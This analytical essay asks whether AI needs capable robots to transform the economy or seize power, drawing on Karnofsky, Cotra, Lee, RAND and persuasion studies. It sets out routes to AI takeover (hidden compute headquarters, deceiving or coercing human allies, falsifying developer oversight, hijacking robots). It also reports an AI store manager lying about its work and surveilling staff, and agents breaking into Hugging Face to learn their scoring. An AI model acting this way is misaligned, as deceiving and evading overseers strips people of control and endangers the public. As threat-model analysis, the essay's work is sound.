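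The same commenter also thinks many knowledge workers would rather live on unemployment benefits or a basic income than do manual work. Existing manual workers might object to a camera that records every movement, and unions or regulators could forbid such cameras. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that people might lose some freedom in exchange for higher productivity, and that the speed of change would depend on regulation and on how well people adapt.

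There is little direct evidence that AI advice makes people much better at manual work. In Hong and colleagues' trial, AI gave beginners no significant advantage at the core laboratory tasks, although the beginners used 2025 models and got help only when they asked for it. Constant guidance from better AI might do more, but it could not raise the safe speed of a press or make up for bricks that have not arrived. A tenfold rise in output would need far more machines, materials and energy as well as better workers.

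### How fast robots could multiply

Production could keep growing much longer if robots did the physical work and built their own replacements. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review economic models of this case and find dramatic effects once machines can reproduce themselves. A network of mines, factories and machines could do this by making everything it needs, even if no single robot could copy itself.

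Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could then double in about a year using current physical technology and plentiful AI, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. Their appendix ends with a longer estimate of "a few years". It also gives US manufacturing figures of $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion that should be in trillions, but this doesn't affect results that depend only on the ratio between them.

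Binder reaches a similar answer by another method. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first essay in his series, uses the same government tables as his breakdown of industrial jobs to calculate how fast physical capital could reproduce itself if labour were no longer scarce. It finds that capital could double roughly every year, even on conservative assumptions and with heavy regulation, a result Binder discusses with Moorhouse. This supports the estimate, but it also assumes that machines can do all the physical work.

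The difference between one year and a few years matters because production usually gets cheaper with experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, as they estimate for the economy as a whole. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the process reaches its physical limits within about six years. If the first three take three years each, the process could last up to 18 years.

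Repairs could slow growth much more than this. If factories could build one new robot a year for every robot at work, and none wore out, the number of robots would double in a year. If half wore out each year, doubling would take about 1.7 years, and if they all lasted only a year, the number would never grow. Lee's concern about worn elbow motors therefore also bears on whether an industrial explosion can start.

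Waiting for parts and new factories would also slow growth. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output doubles about every three years on average and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. Most components are not in short supply, but the high-precision gears known as reducers limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. Epoch AI puts that at about 30 times current output, but it is only about eight times the rate of humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond. Davidson and Hadshar add that manufacturers could convert existing plants before building new ones, and that the number of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years.

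Whether raw materials and energy would limit growth is more disputed. One LessWrong commenter argues that their prices would soar as soon as robots made labour cheap. Davidson and Hadshar answer that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or used resources more efficiently. Another commenter replies that for most of history, humans lived close to the limit of what the land could feed. A solar-powered factory also cannot double until its panels have collected enough energy to make as many new ones, which currently takes about a year. Better technology could shorten that time, since some plants, which also grow on sunlight, double in a day or two.

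Davidson and Hadshar use similar biological examples for their last stage. They think very small machines might eventually double in number within days, because fruit flies, which have brains, can do so. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world*, a later podcast with Davidson and Will MacAskill, covers the case for doubling every week. These speeds would require technology that doesn't exist, and they don't help estimate what AI could produce with today's robots.

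### Twenty more years without good robot hands

Suppose roboticists are right and robot hands remain poor until about 2046. Under Jones and Tonetti's assumptions, unlimited remote work would raise output by around 20%. If half of the displaced workers also found useful physical jobs, the gain would be 50% to 90% at elasticities of 0.3 to 0.5. Direction from AI might then make physical work 50% more productive, an increase well below even the low end of the range for workers and firms.

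Together, these gains would make the economy two to three times as large as it would otherwise be. If they were spread over 20 years, on top of the usual 2% annual growth, the economy would grow about 6% to 8% a year. The largest uncertainties are the elasticity and how well people work under AI direction. If both turned out badly, the gain could be as small as 20%, which would add less than one percentage point to annual growth.

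Growth of 6% to 8% would be an enormous change for a rich country, but it might not match the industrial revolution. On Dingel and Neiman's figures, jobs that can be done remotely account for 46% of US wages and probably less worldwide, so automating them would fall just short of Open Philanthropy's threshold of half of all wages. Growth would also slow once AI had taken over this work and people were working about as well as they could. Robots that built more robots could have sustained it, so losing that feedback loop would be the main economic effect of poor robot hands.

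Even if robot hands remain poor, simpler robots could still spread, especially in factories, as Brooks expects. If they took over another sixth of the economy's work, the automated share would rise from about a third to a half. At an elasticity of 0.5, that could raise output from 1.5 times today's level to 2 times, not counting any gains from people changing jobs or receiving better instructions.

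## Whether AI could take and hold power without robots

An AI could greatly enlarge an economy without gaining power over it, if its owners could still switch it off, and it could gain power without adding to output. Whether an AI would need robots to take over is therefore a separate question from whether it would need them to transform the economy. The answer also depends on whether the forecast is about an AI causing serious harm, keeping lasting control over people, or causing human extinction and surviving it.

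| Outcome | What AI would need | Would it need robots? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious harm, such as a disaster that kills many people | Access to important computer systems, or a few helpers, for a short time | No |
| Lasting control over governments, armies or economies | Enough people who keep working for it, and too few who can stop it | Probably not, but robots would make its control more secure |
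| Extinction that AI survives | Mines, factories and power stations that run without people | Yes, or other machines that can do the same work |

Most of the difference comes from how long the AI depends on people. An accomplice in a cyberattack might have to cooperate for a week. An AI that controls a country needs people to keep the power stations running for as long as it stays in control. If everyone is dead, machines have to do all the work.

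### Karnofsky's case for a takeover without bodies

Karnofsky, whose PASTA scenario also starts with AI doing desk work, made a well-known case in 2022 that AI without bodies could overpower humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he uses "defeat" literally, to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He leaves aside why an AI would want to do this and supposes, for the sake of argument, that people keep building AI systems that cooperate with each other against humanity.

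Earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, imagined a superintelligence that could hack, manipulate people and invent weapons far better than any human. Karnofsky finds this plausible, but his argument needs only an AI that can do whatever a person could do remotely from a computer. He assumes such an AI arrives around 2036. Training it takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by Cotra, he calculates that the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and look for cheaper ways to run themselves.

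The comparison with the armed forces overstates what the AI could do, because soldiers, unlike remote workers, can guard a building. Another of Karnofsky's comparisons is better. He asks readers to imagine a vast population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. They could steal, spy and bribe on a huge scale, but they would need somebody on Earth to do anything physical.

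Karnofsky argues that AI could get around the obvious defence, turning off its servers, by setting up a "headquarters" where nobody would shut it down. It might recruit human allies through deception, threats or a promise of better treatment once it was in charge. These allies could rent property and servers in their own names, and the operation would look like an ordinary business to the authorities. Alternatively, the AI could falsify what its developer sees, so that it seemed to be doing its job while it used the company's computers for something else.

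A secret headquarters would have far fewer than hundreds of millions of digital workers. Epoch AI's calculation for the economy allowed about 40 per high-end chip, so a hidden site with 10,000 chips could run about 400,000, still more than all but a few companies employ.

In the next stage of Karnofsky's scenario, the AI uses its headquarters to build factories, robots and military equipment, develop weapons, or work with people, some of them unwitting, to manufacture robots with back doors that let AI take control. He also expects that people will by then have put AI in charge of many cars, robots and military drones because it is profitable. His argument therefore supports the claim that AI could start a bid for power without robots better than the claim that it could finish one. If robots still work poorly, human allies would have to do much of the building and fighting, or the AI would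 have to take over equipment that armies already own.

The argument also relies heavily on AI systems everywhere cooperating with one another. Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could overpower the rest. He replies that this balance doesn't help if the systems share a goal that people don't. But if some systems stayed loyal to people, the defenders would have millions of digital workers too. He expects some warning signs before a takeover, although he thinks hostile AI would mostly behave well until it had a real chance of winning, as rebels often do before a revolution.

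However many AIs there are, the early stages of taking power without robots depend on getting people to help. Researchers have since tested how well AI persuades people, and a few companies have let AI hire people.

### How well AI persuades people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, usually for about nine minutes. Before and after, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about the issue. The most persuasive model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people nearly 12 points further than a control group. In one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

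These results give only limited support to the idea that a much more capable AI would be irresistibly persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Training methods mattered more than size, since two versions of GPT-4o that probably differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The models persuaded best when they filled the conversation with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. However, the experiments only tested models up to early 2025, and a developer or an AI that made persuasion its main goal might do considerably better.

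An AI that relies on human allies needs them to act as well as agree with it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, for causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, with their own names and email addresses. In the first of two studies, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. In the second, the increase was 19.7 points, or 23.7 when the AI could choose freely among several persuasive techniques. Participants also became more likely to give money to the organisation behind the petition.

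The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but produced signatures mainly from people who already had. The effect on signatures is closer to Karnofsky's idea of recruitment, because an AI looking for allies would do best to start with people who already sympathised. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, while helping an AI hide from the authorities could mean years in prison. The researchers were also paying participants to have the conversation.

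Outside an experiment, the AI also has to get people to talk about the right subject. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some participants to a version with secret instructions. For the next eight weeks, it argued against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

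Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from no effect. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the participants had voted on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the stealth persuasion would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

The secret instructions failed partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform partway through. The mentions had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. More mentions did not seem to help, since participants whose habits gave the chatbot more chances were no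 more persuaded. Participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

A chatbot would have even fewer chances to influence users on elections than it had on basic income. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms.

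This is good evidence that a company could not easily steer public opinion by secretly changing its chatbot's instructions, although the researchers deliberately kept the chatbot restrained and the participants knew they were in a study. It is weaker evidence about an AI looking for allies. Such an AI would not have to wait for the right topic to come up, because it could write to strangers, pretend to be a person or offer money. It would also need relatively few successes. More than 300 million people a month used AI tools in 2024, so recruiting one in a million would have produced more than 300 allies. An experiment with a few thousand participants measures the average effect and would almost certainly not include anyone that unusual.

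### AI agents that hire people

Paying people may be easier than winning them over. A website called RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let AI agents hire people for tasks the agents cannot do themselves. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February and found that 99 (32.7%) had arrived through software connections rather than the ordinary web page. People can use the same connections, so this doesn't prove that autonomous AIs wrote those listings. The count would also have missed any AI that controlled a web browser, because it would have looked like a person.

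The site had plenty of willing workers but few employers who actually hired them. The median task paid $25. The site reported 539,000 registered workers, and the listings had attracted more than 50,000 applications, but people appear to have filled only 295 of the 12,049 places on offer.

The market still looked small in the spring. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) counted 779 genuine tasks in listings collected on 31 May, nearly all from RentAHuman. Of these, 48.5% required physical action, but only 72 were labelled as having an AI agent or bot as the employer, and those 72 came from 20 displayed names. Requesters had already cancelled more than half of the 779. Of two rival sites, one had a single listing and the other had none.

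The labels are also unreliable. In the February data, the site marked 300 of the 303 employers as human, including all 99 that had used software connections. Applicants therefore could not reliably tell whether they would be working for a person or an AI.

Andon Labs tests AI agents in real businesses. Its agent Luna runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, with a $100,000 budget and a credit card. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's agents advertise jobs, read applications and interview candidates by phone because they need staff for physical tasks. Luna hired two people for the shop. But Moneywise notes that humans signed the lease and still approve large purchases, and the shop's workers are legally employees of Andon Labs.

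Luna has not been a very capable manager. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public record of AI incidents, reports that Luna made false statements about what it had done, monitored its employees and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. A later entry, *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), describes the first known case of an AI manager dismissing a worker, for repeated lateness, and adds that the experiment lost a lot of money.

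Even the dismissal was not fully Luna's own decision. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company. Human staff then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

These cases show that AI can get people to do physical work when a company supplies the bank account, the lease and the legal responsibility. An AI trying to take power would have to deceive or replace the people who supply those things. Someone paid $25 for an errand can also quit at any time. An AI could split a dangerous plan into errands that look harmless, but any helper might become suspicious and report it, which is partly why robots would be valuable to it. If each helper has an independent 1% chance of alerting the authorities, ten helpers carry about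 a 10% risk of exposure and 100 helpers about 63%.

AI can hack computer systems without human helpers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluators were scoring them, which is very different from seeking power.

### Holding power while people do the work

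Cotra considers it plausible that AI could take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for essential physical tasks. Human rulers also rely on others for physical work, such as repairing power stations, and they stay in power because enough officials, soldiers and workers keep doing their jobs, out of belief, fear or habit. An AI might rule in the same way.

Lee, who is much more sceptical about robots, accepts part of this. In their debate, Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI makes all the high-level decisions and people wear cameras and are told exactly what to do through earpieces. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost. It resembles the first stage of the industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe.

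Lee's concession depends on the people being willing, which he doubts, and he says he hopes they would not put up with it. But his doubt is political, and a roboticist has no special knowledge of how much people will tolerate. People have often obeyed rulers they hated, particularly when each expected the others to obey. An AI's subjects might not know who was in charge if its orders came through a company or government they already trusted.

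An AI would still be more vulnerable than a human dictator in one respect, because technicians could stop it by cutting the power to its data centres. It would need the people who could disable it to keep cooperating, or at least guards to keep them away. Robot guards would not have to be dexterous, and armed drones might be enough. Fairly crude machines could therefore prolong an AI's control, while dexterous robots would matter mainly for replacing the workers.

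### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a "self-sufficient AI population" as a milestone for when AI could do without people. Such a population consists of AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them, and it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

To survive the first few weeks, the AI would have to keep the electricity on and repair whatever broke. At first it could multiply by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. Once those improvements ran out, it would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power supplies. Over longer periods it would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect itself from dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take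 new science well beyond what people know today.

The milestone depends on how people have used AI as well as what AI can do. An AI might be able to run every power station with robots, but if people had never installed the robots, the power could fail before the AI built them. Cotra does not expect a long delay between AI gaining an ability and people using it. AI companies already automate as much of their research as they can, and she doubts that regulation, custom or physical bottlenecks would hold back the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

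She chose the milestone because it bears on extinction. An AI that killed everyone before it could maintain itself would also destroy itself. To survive, it would first need to become self-sufficient, which it might do by manipulating people into building the machines. Taking over requires less than self-sufficiency, and she warns against waiting for AI to become self-sufficient before putting safeguards in place.

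Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of the gap comes from their dispute over whether hardware or software holds robots back, but they also disagree about the importance of unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. His reason is that thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. An AI that had never worked in a chip factory would have the same problem, even with excellent robots.

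Cotra answers that automating chip production would be very profitable, so companies will probably train AI on that tacit knowledge while the specialists are still there to demonstrate it. She adds that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee agrees that companies will try, but he is less sure that it would be as profitable as Cotra thinks. He guesses that chip factories have already automated most routine work and that the remaining work is unusual repairs.

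Cotra's second answer would be stronger if the AI had plenty of time. A factory that is losing money can survive months of mistakes, but an AI would have to correct its mistakes before its chips wore out and its power stations failed. Spare parts, stockpiled fuel and fewer running copies of itself would all give it more time. An AI that had planned for the disappearance of humans could arrange these in advance, so it might survive with less automation than one surprised by a plague that killed them.

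Cotra and Lee also consider a route without ordinary robots, in which a superintelligence directs people and machines in a laboratory to produce tiny, partly biological devices that copy themselves. Cotra finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee thinks a great deal of AI would probably find some solution eventually, but that it might take decades to develop. They disagree about how much an extremely capable mind can discover quickly, and a robotics expert has little special insight into that question.

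### How many people AI would still need

AI will probably need fewer and fewer people before it can do without them completely. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, including everyone who works in the mines, factories and power stations that supply them.

She can imagine that number falling to thousands, with millions of robots doing most of the work and a few people handling the leftover tasks, as they already do in almost fully automated factories. Lee disagrees because jobs such as logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling under floors to connect cables are scattered all over the world. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody would have to be at that mine for the other 1%. He suggests that a society run by AI would need tens of millions of people, though he says he does not know the exact figure. He adds that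 if a thousand people were enough, the AI could replace them with robots, even if they broke down every week, and keep building more.

Lee is right that a small group of people cannot be everywhere, but this argument assumes that AI would need something like the whole modern economy. Binder's calculation for a self-reproducing industry left out restaurants, schools and most consumer goods, and an AI could also stockpile rare materials or use less efficient chips that need fewer of them. These savings might greatly reduce the number of people needed without bringing it down to thousands. Neither Cotra nor Lee has worked out how many people each part of the supply chain needs, though Cotra would like someone to map this and track the total over time.

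The number of people an AI needs matters because each of them can refuse to work. If it needs tens of millions, it has to win over, deceive or frighten whole countries, and a large strike could threaten its survival. Cotra points out that if it needs a few thousand, a small group of volunteers or coerced workers might be enough. Slow progress in robotics would keep the number high and so preserve people's bargaining power, even under an AI that already had considerable control over them.

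### RAND's study of extinction

The research organisation RAND examined the most extreme outcome, human extinction, in a May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lead author Michael Vermeer writes that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. The team considered only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

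The team considered whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for it to do so with nuclear weapons, because people are too numerous and widely spread. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species, but the team could not rule out a worse outcome. They concluded that very powerful greenhouse gases could heat the planet enough to make it uninhabitable, although AI's role was unclear.

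According to the report's wording in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, an AI would need four things to be a true extinction threat:

- The objective of causing extinction.
- The ability to integrate with key "cyber-physical systems", meaning physical equipment under computer control.
- The ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.
- The ability to persuade or deceive people into taking actions, and to avoid detection.

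The second and third are physical. An AI might get control of equipment by hacking it or by having people operate it, but it could not keep running without human maintainers unless machines had replaced them. RAND expects that the infrastructure AI depends on today would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. The shutdown would end the plan along with the AI, because the AI would still have to hunt down survivors who had isolated themselves. The team therefore thought the AI would need to be self-sufficient even if it did not care about its own survival.

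Vermeer concludes that it would be immensely hard, but not impossible, for AI to cause human extinction. He thinks an AI would need all four capabilities to do so, and that someone could plausibly create one that had them, perhaps unintentionally. He favours safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better monitoring of disease over a halt to AI development.

Critics reply that RAND studied the wrong sequence of events, because an AI could take control without killing everyone and, once firmly in control, would have no need to hurry. Conquerors usually win by destroying their opponents' ability or will to resist. The German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands then surrendered. An AI in a similar position could keep people working as long as it needed them, have them build the machines that would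 replace them, and decide their fate later. It would also not be limited to the three methods RAND examined.

This reply is a convincing criticism of relying on robots' limitations for safety. If AI could gain lasting control without robots, slow progress in robotics would postpone extinction but not prevent the loss of control that made it possible. But the reply assumes that control would last. If Lee is right about robots, an AI might have to keep tens of millions of people working for decades, including the engineers building their own replacements. Throughout that time it would have to prevent revolts, strikes and sabotage, and outcompete or subdue any AI systems that still sided with people. The Dutch example also illustrates the difficulty, because the occupation lasted only five years before Germany lost the war.

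### Taking over other people's robots

Purely cognitive AI might be able to take over robots that belong to somebody else. In a second RAND paper, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from acting for a hostile power. The attacker might be a criminal, a terrorist group, another country or an AI that nobody controls. A weakness common to many robots could let the attacker command them all at once.

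The paper's warning covers driverless cars and drones as well as household and business robots, so it does not depend on robots having dexterous hands. A car can block a road or hit someone without them. Brooks could therefore be right about dexterity even if this danger grew every year. For example, Waymo's plan for 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 would put many heavy machines under the control of one company's software.

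Existing robots would be more useful for causing serious harm than for holding power. Hijacked cars could bring a city to a halt, but they could not run its power station, and their owners would start disabling them once they understood what was happening. Vermeer and colleagues are most concerned about a later combination of human-level AI and robots that can move around easily, handle objects skilfully and carry their own powerful computers. They add that by then robots may be doing so much of the repair work that too few trained humans are left to restore basic services after an attack.

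*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of "Robot Insurgency", a RAND exercise that rehearsed how the US government might respond to an AI that controls robots and drones. Participants played a committee of the National Security Council. RAND explains in a note that the AI also controls systems that run water and power supplies. Those systems already exist, so an AI that could break into them would not have to wait for progress in robotics.

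According to the paper, ordinary security practices could reduce much of the risk if manufacturers applied them properly. It also recommends designing robots for safety from the start, setting minimum security standards, banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities, and favouring specialised machines over general ones. It concedes that most comprehensive restrictions would harm the United States' economic competitiveness, and it warns that Chinese companies might come to supply most of the country's robots.

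Brooks and Lee expect robots to be specialised. A robot that can only pack boxes would be of little use to a hijacker. The general-purpose robots that Cotra expects to run mines, factories and power stations would be much more useful, for an attack and for keeping an AI running afterwards.

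## How much weight a roboticist's forecast deserves

A roboticist can judge better than most people how soon a machine could do the repairs at a power station. But a forecast of transformative AI also depends on whether an AI could keep the human repair crew obedient until then, which is a question about politics, and on how quickly a million copies of an AI could design a better machine, which is mostly a question about AI research. Expertise in one of these fields is not enough to make the whole forecast reliable.

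### Experts outside their field

The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it did not work. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) uses Pauling as an example of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks competence.

Ballantyne defines a field by its questions, which can be very narrow, and an expert as someone with enough evidence and skill to answer them reliably. He calls a question "hybridized" if it needs evidence or skills from several fields. For example, explaining the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period takes geologists, palaeontologists, climatologists and oceanographers. Anyone who knows only one of the fields involved has a reason to be less confident. Ballantyne thinks people can rarely dismiss that reason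 by claiming that the other fields have nothing relevant to add, that their own evidence is conclusive, or that their skills carry over.

By this standard, roboticists, AI researchers and economists all trespass if they confidently predict when purely cognitive AI will transform the world, because the answer depends on machine learning, economics, laboratory science and politics. AI researchers also trespass when they forecast progress in robotics, since they may know how to train a model to control a robotic hand without knowing how long the hand's finger joints will last.

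Brooks is a harder case than Pauling. He began a master's degree in machine learning in January 1976, so language models are less foreign to him than cancer was to Pauling, a chemist. But by Ballantyne's narrow definition, fifty years of work in AI is not enough to make someone an expert on what the latest models can do.

The claim that skills carry over deserves the most attention, because both groups rely on it. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots than the others when the experimenters changed the target's depth. Their knowledge transferred because the new task worked the same way as the old one. In another study, researchers told children that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters answered with a number, because arithmetic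 had worked on all their other problems.

AI researchers risk the same mistake if they assume more data and computing power will do for robot hands what they did for language. Brooks's argument about touch is essentially that the two problems work differently. Roboticists risk it too if they assume software will spread as slowly as robots have, even though generative AI reached most working-age Americans within four years.

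Roboticists can contribute more safely by making conditional claims. Ballantyne counts claims of the form "if another field shows this, then that follows" as part of an expert's own field. A roboticist could say that a certain arm could not tighten a bolt by feel even if an AI controlled it as well as the best human operator. An AI researcher could say how long a model would need to learn to use a hand with good touch sensors, if somebody built one. Together they could make a forecast that neither could make well alone. They would still have no experience to draw on in judging how good robots would be five years after AI had overtaken every human researcher, because nobody does.

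Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more tolerant of trespassers. They argue that people have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. But people must also know whom to defer to and how, which includes taking the state of the debate in the other field very seriously. So an AI researcher who predicts good robots by 2030 should be able to explain why many roboticists disagree, and a roboticist who dismisses language models should know what current models can do.

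### Regular patterns and prompt feedback

Experts' intuitions can be unreliable even within their own field. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how badly they can fail, while Gary Klein studied firefighters whose intuitions were excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the two compared their views and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment contains regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

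Nurses in neonatal intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Stock pickers do not meet the conditions, because prices already reflect any useful pattern that is public. Long-range political forecasters do not meet them either. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experts were no better at such forecasts than ordinary newspaper readers.

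A person can be skilled at one task and poor at another that looks similar. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is typical. It gives a rough guide to whose judgement to trust on which questions about robots and AI.

| Judgement | Typical wait for feedback | Who gets regular practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
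| Whether a gripper will hold a wet glass | Seconds | Roboticists |
| Whether a change in training will improve a model | Days to months | AI researchers |
| Whether a robot will survive a year in a customer's factory | A year | Roboticists who sell robots |
| Whether good robot hands will be on sale in ten years | Ten years | Nobody |
| When AI will transform the economy | Perhaps decades | Nobody |

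Roboticists' opinions about existing machines deserve much more trust than their predictions of when those machines will improve. In January 2026 Brooks listed faults in humanoid robots that he could judge from long practice: they grasped objects painfully slowly, could not get up after a fall, ran for minutes rather than hours on a battery, and could not recharge themselves. He could not have learned by practice to predict how long other engineers will take to fix these faults, because nobody lives through enough ten-year forecasts to become good at them that way.

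AI researchers are in the same position. Someone who trains models every week may have a good sense of what the next model will do but little idea of what AI will do in 2040.

A forecaster's confidence cannot replace feedback on how accurate their forecasts are. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt strongly that he knew how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. The confidence with which Brooks defends his views on touch, or an AI executive promises household robots, is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

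Technology is probably more predictable than politics, because some trends, such as the falling price of computing, have been fairly steady for decades. Kahneman and Klein report that simple statistical rules often beat human judges when the available clues are weak, because the rules treat similar cases alike. That is a reason to prefer measured trends, where they exist, to anyone's sense of timing. Their conditions apply to intuitions, not to arguments that other people can check. For example, people can check Brooks's claim that a video of a hand does not show how hard the fingers press, however good or bad he is at guessing dates.

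### Brooks's record

Brooks has done more than most forecasters to let people check his forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and he has promised to review them every year until 2050. In January 2026 he concluded that they had "held up pretty well", though they were a little too optimistic overall.

The form of the predictions makes this record less impressive than it sounds. The full list in Brooks's summer 2026 review contains 53 dates. Of these, 36 are "no earlier than" a given year and six are "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. Only ten are dates *by* which Brooks expects something to happen, and one has no label. About four fifths of the dates are therefore lower bounds. A pessimist who believed that nothing on the list would ever happen would so far have been right about every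 lower bound that Brooks got right.

His predictions about Mars show the problem. In 2018 he predicted that people on Mars would not use cargo already delivered there until at least 2032, and that there would be no permanent colony before 2036. He now considers both dates wildly optimistic, but because they are lower bounds, he expects to mark the predictions "not wrong".

A lower bound on a date is more informative when other people expect the event sooner. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and he recalls that his pessimism greatly offended people. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He deserves credit for that prediction and for doubting claims about driverless cars and flying taxis when investors were spending billions on them.

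Brooks also grades his own predictions, and the hardest ones to grade depend on how terms are defined. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo appears to have beaten that date by years. Brooks replies that people still help the cars remotely and go out to close doors that passengers leave open, so companies have not delivered what they promised. He labels such cases "hemming and hawing" and still wants to claim accuracy for them. An outside judge might well call this prediction clearly wrong and too pessimistic.

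He doesn't always choose the definition that favours him. He predicted that 50 of the 100 largest US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, and he decided to count services like Waymo's, which made the prediction easier to refute. He then marked it as correct about 18 months early because he did not expect Waymo to expand fast enough to prove him wrong.

Brooks's record on cognitive AI is weaker. In 2018 he predicted that a new "next big thing" in AI, beyond deep learning, would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that researchers had already published the key idea. He counts this prediction as a success because language models became famous in 2023 and rely on a paper from 2017. But he admits that he "had no idea it would be LLMs" and that he was lucky with the date. Language models are also, by his own description, a form of deep learning, so a strict judge could say that nothing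 beyond deep learning has emerged.

Brooks also did not foresee how quickly flights of a physical technology, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, would grow. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, growth of about 38% a year, which he calls a very high rate for any complex technology. His general rule that new technology takes longer than its promoters claim worked well for flying cars and Mars, but it did not help him identify the exceptions, and transformative AI would be one if it comes soon.

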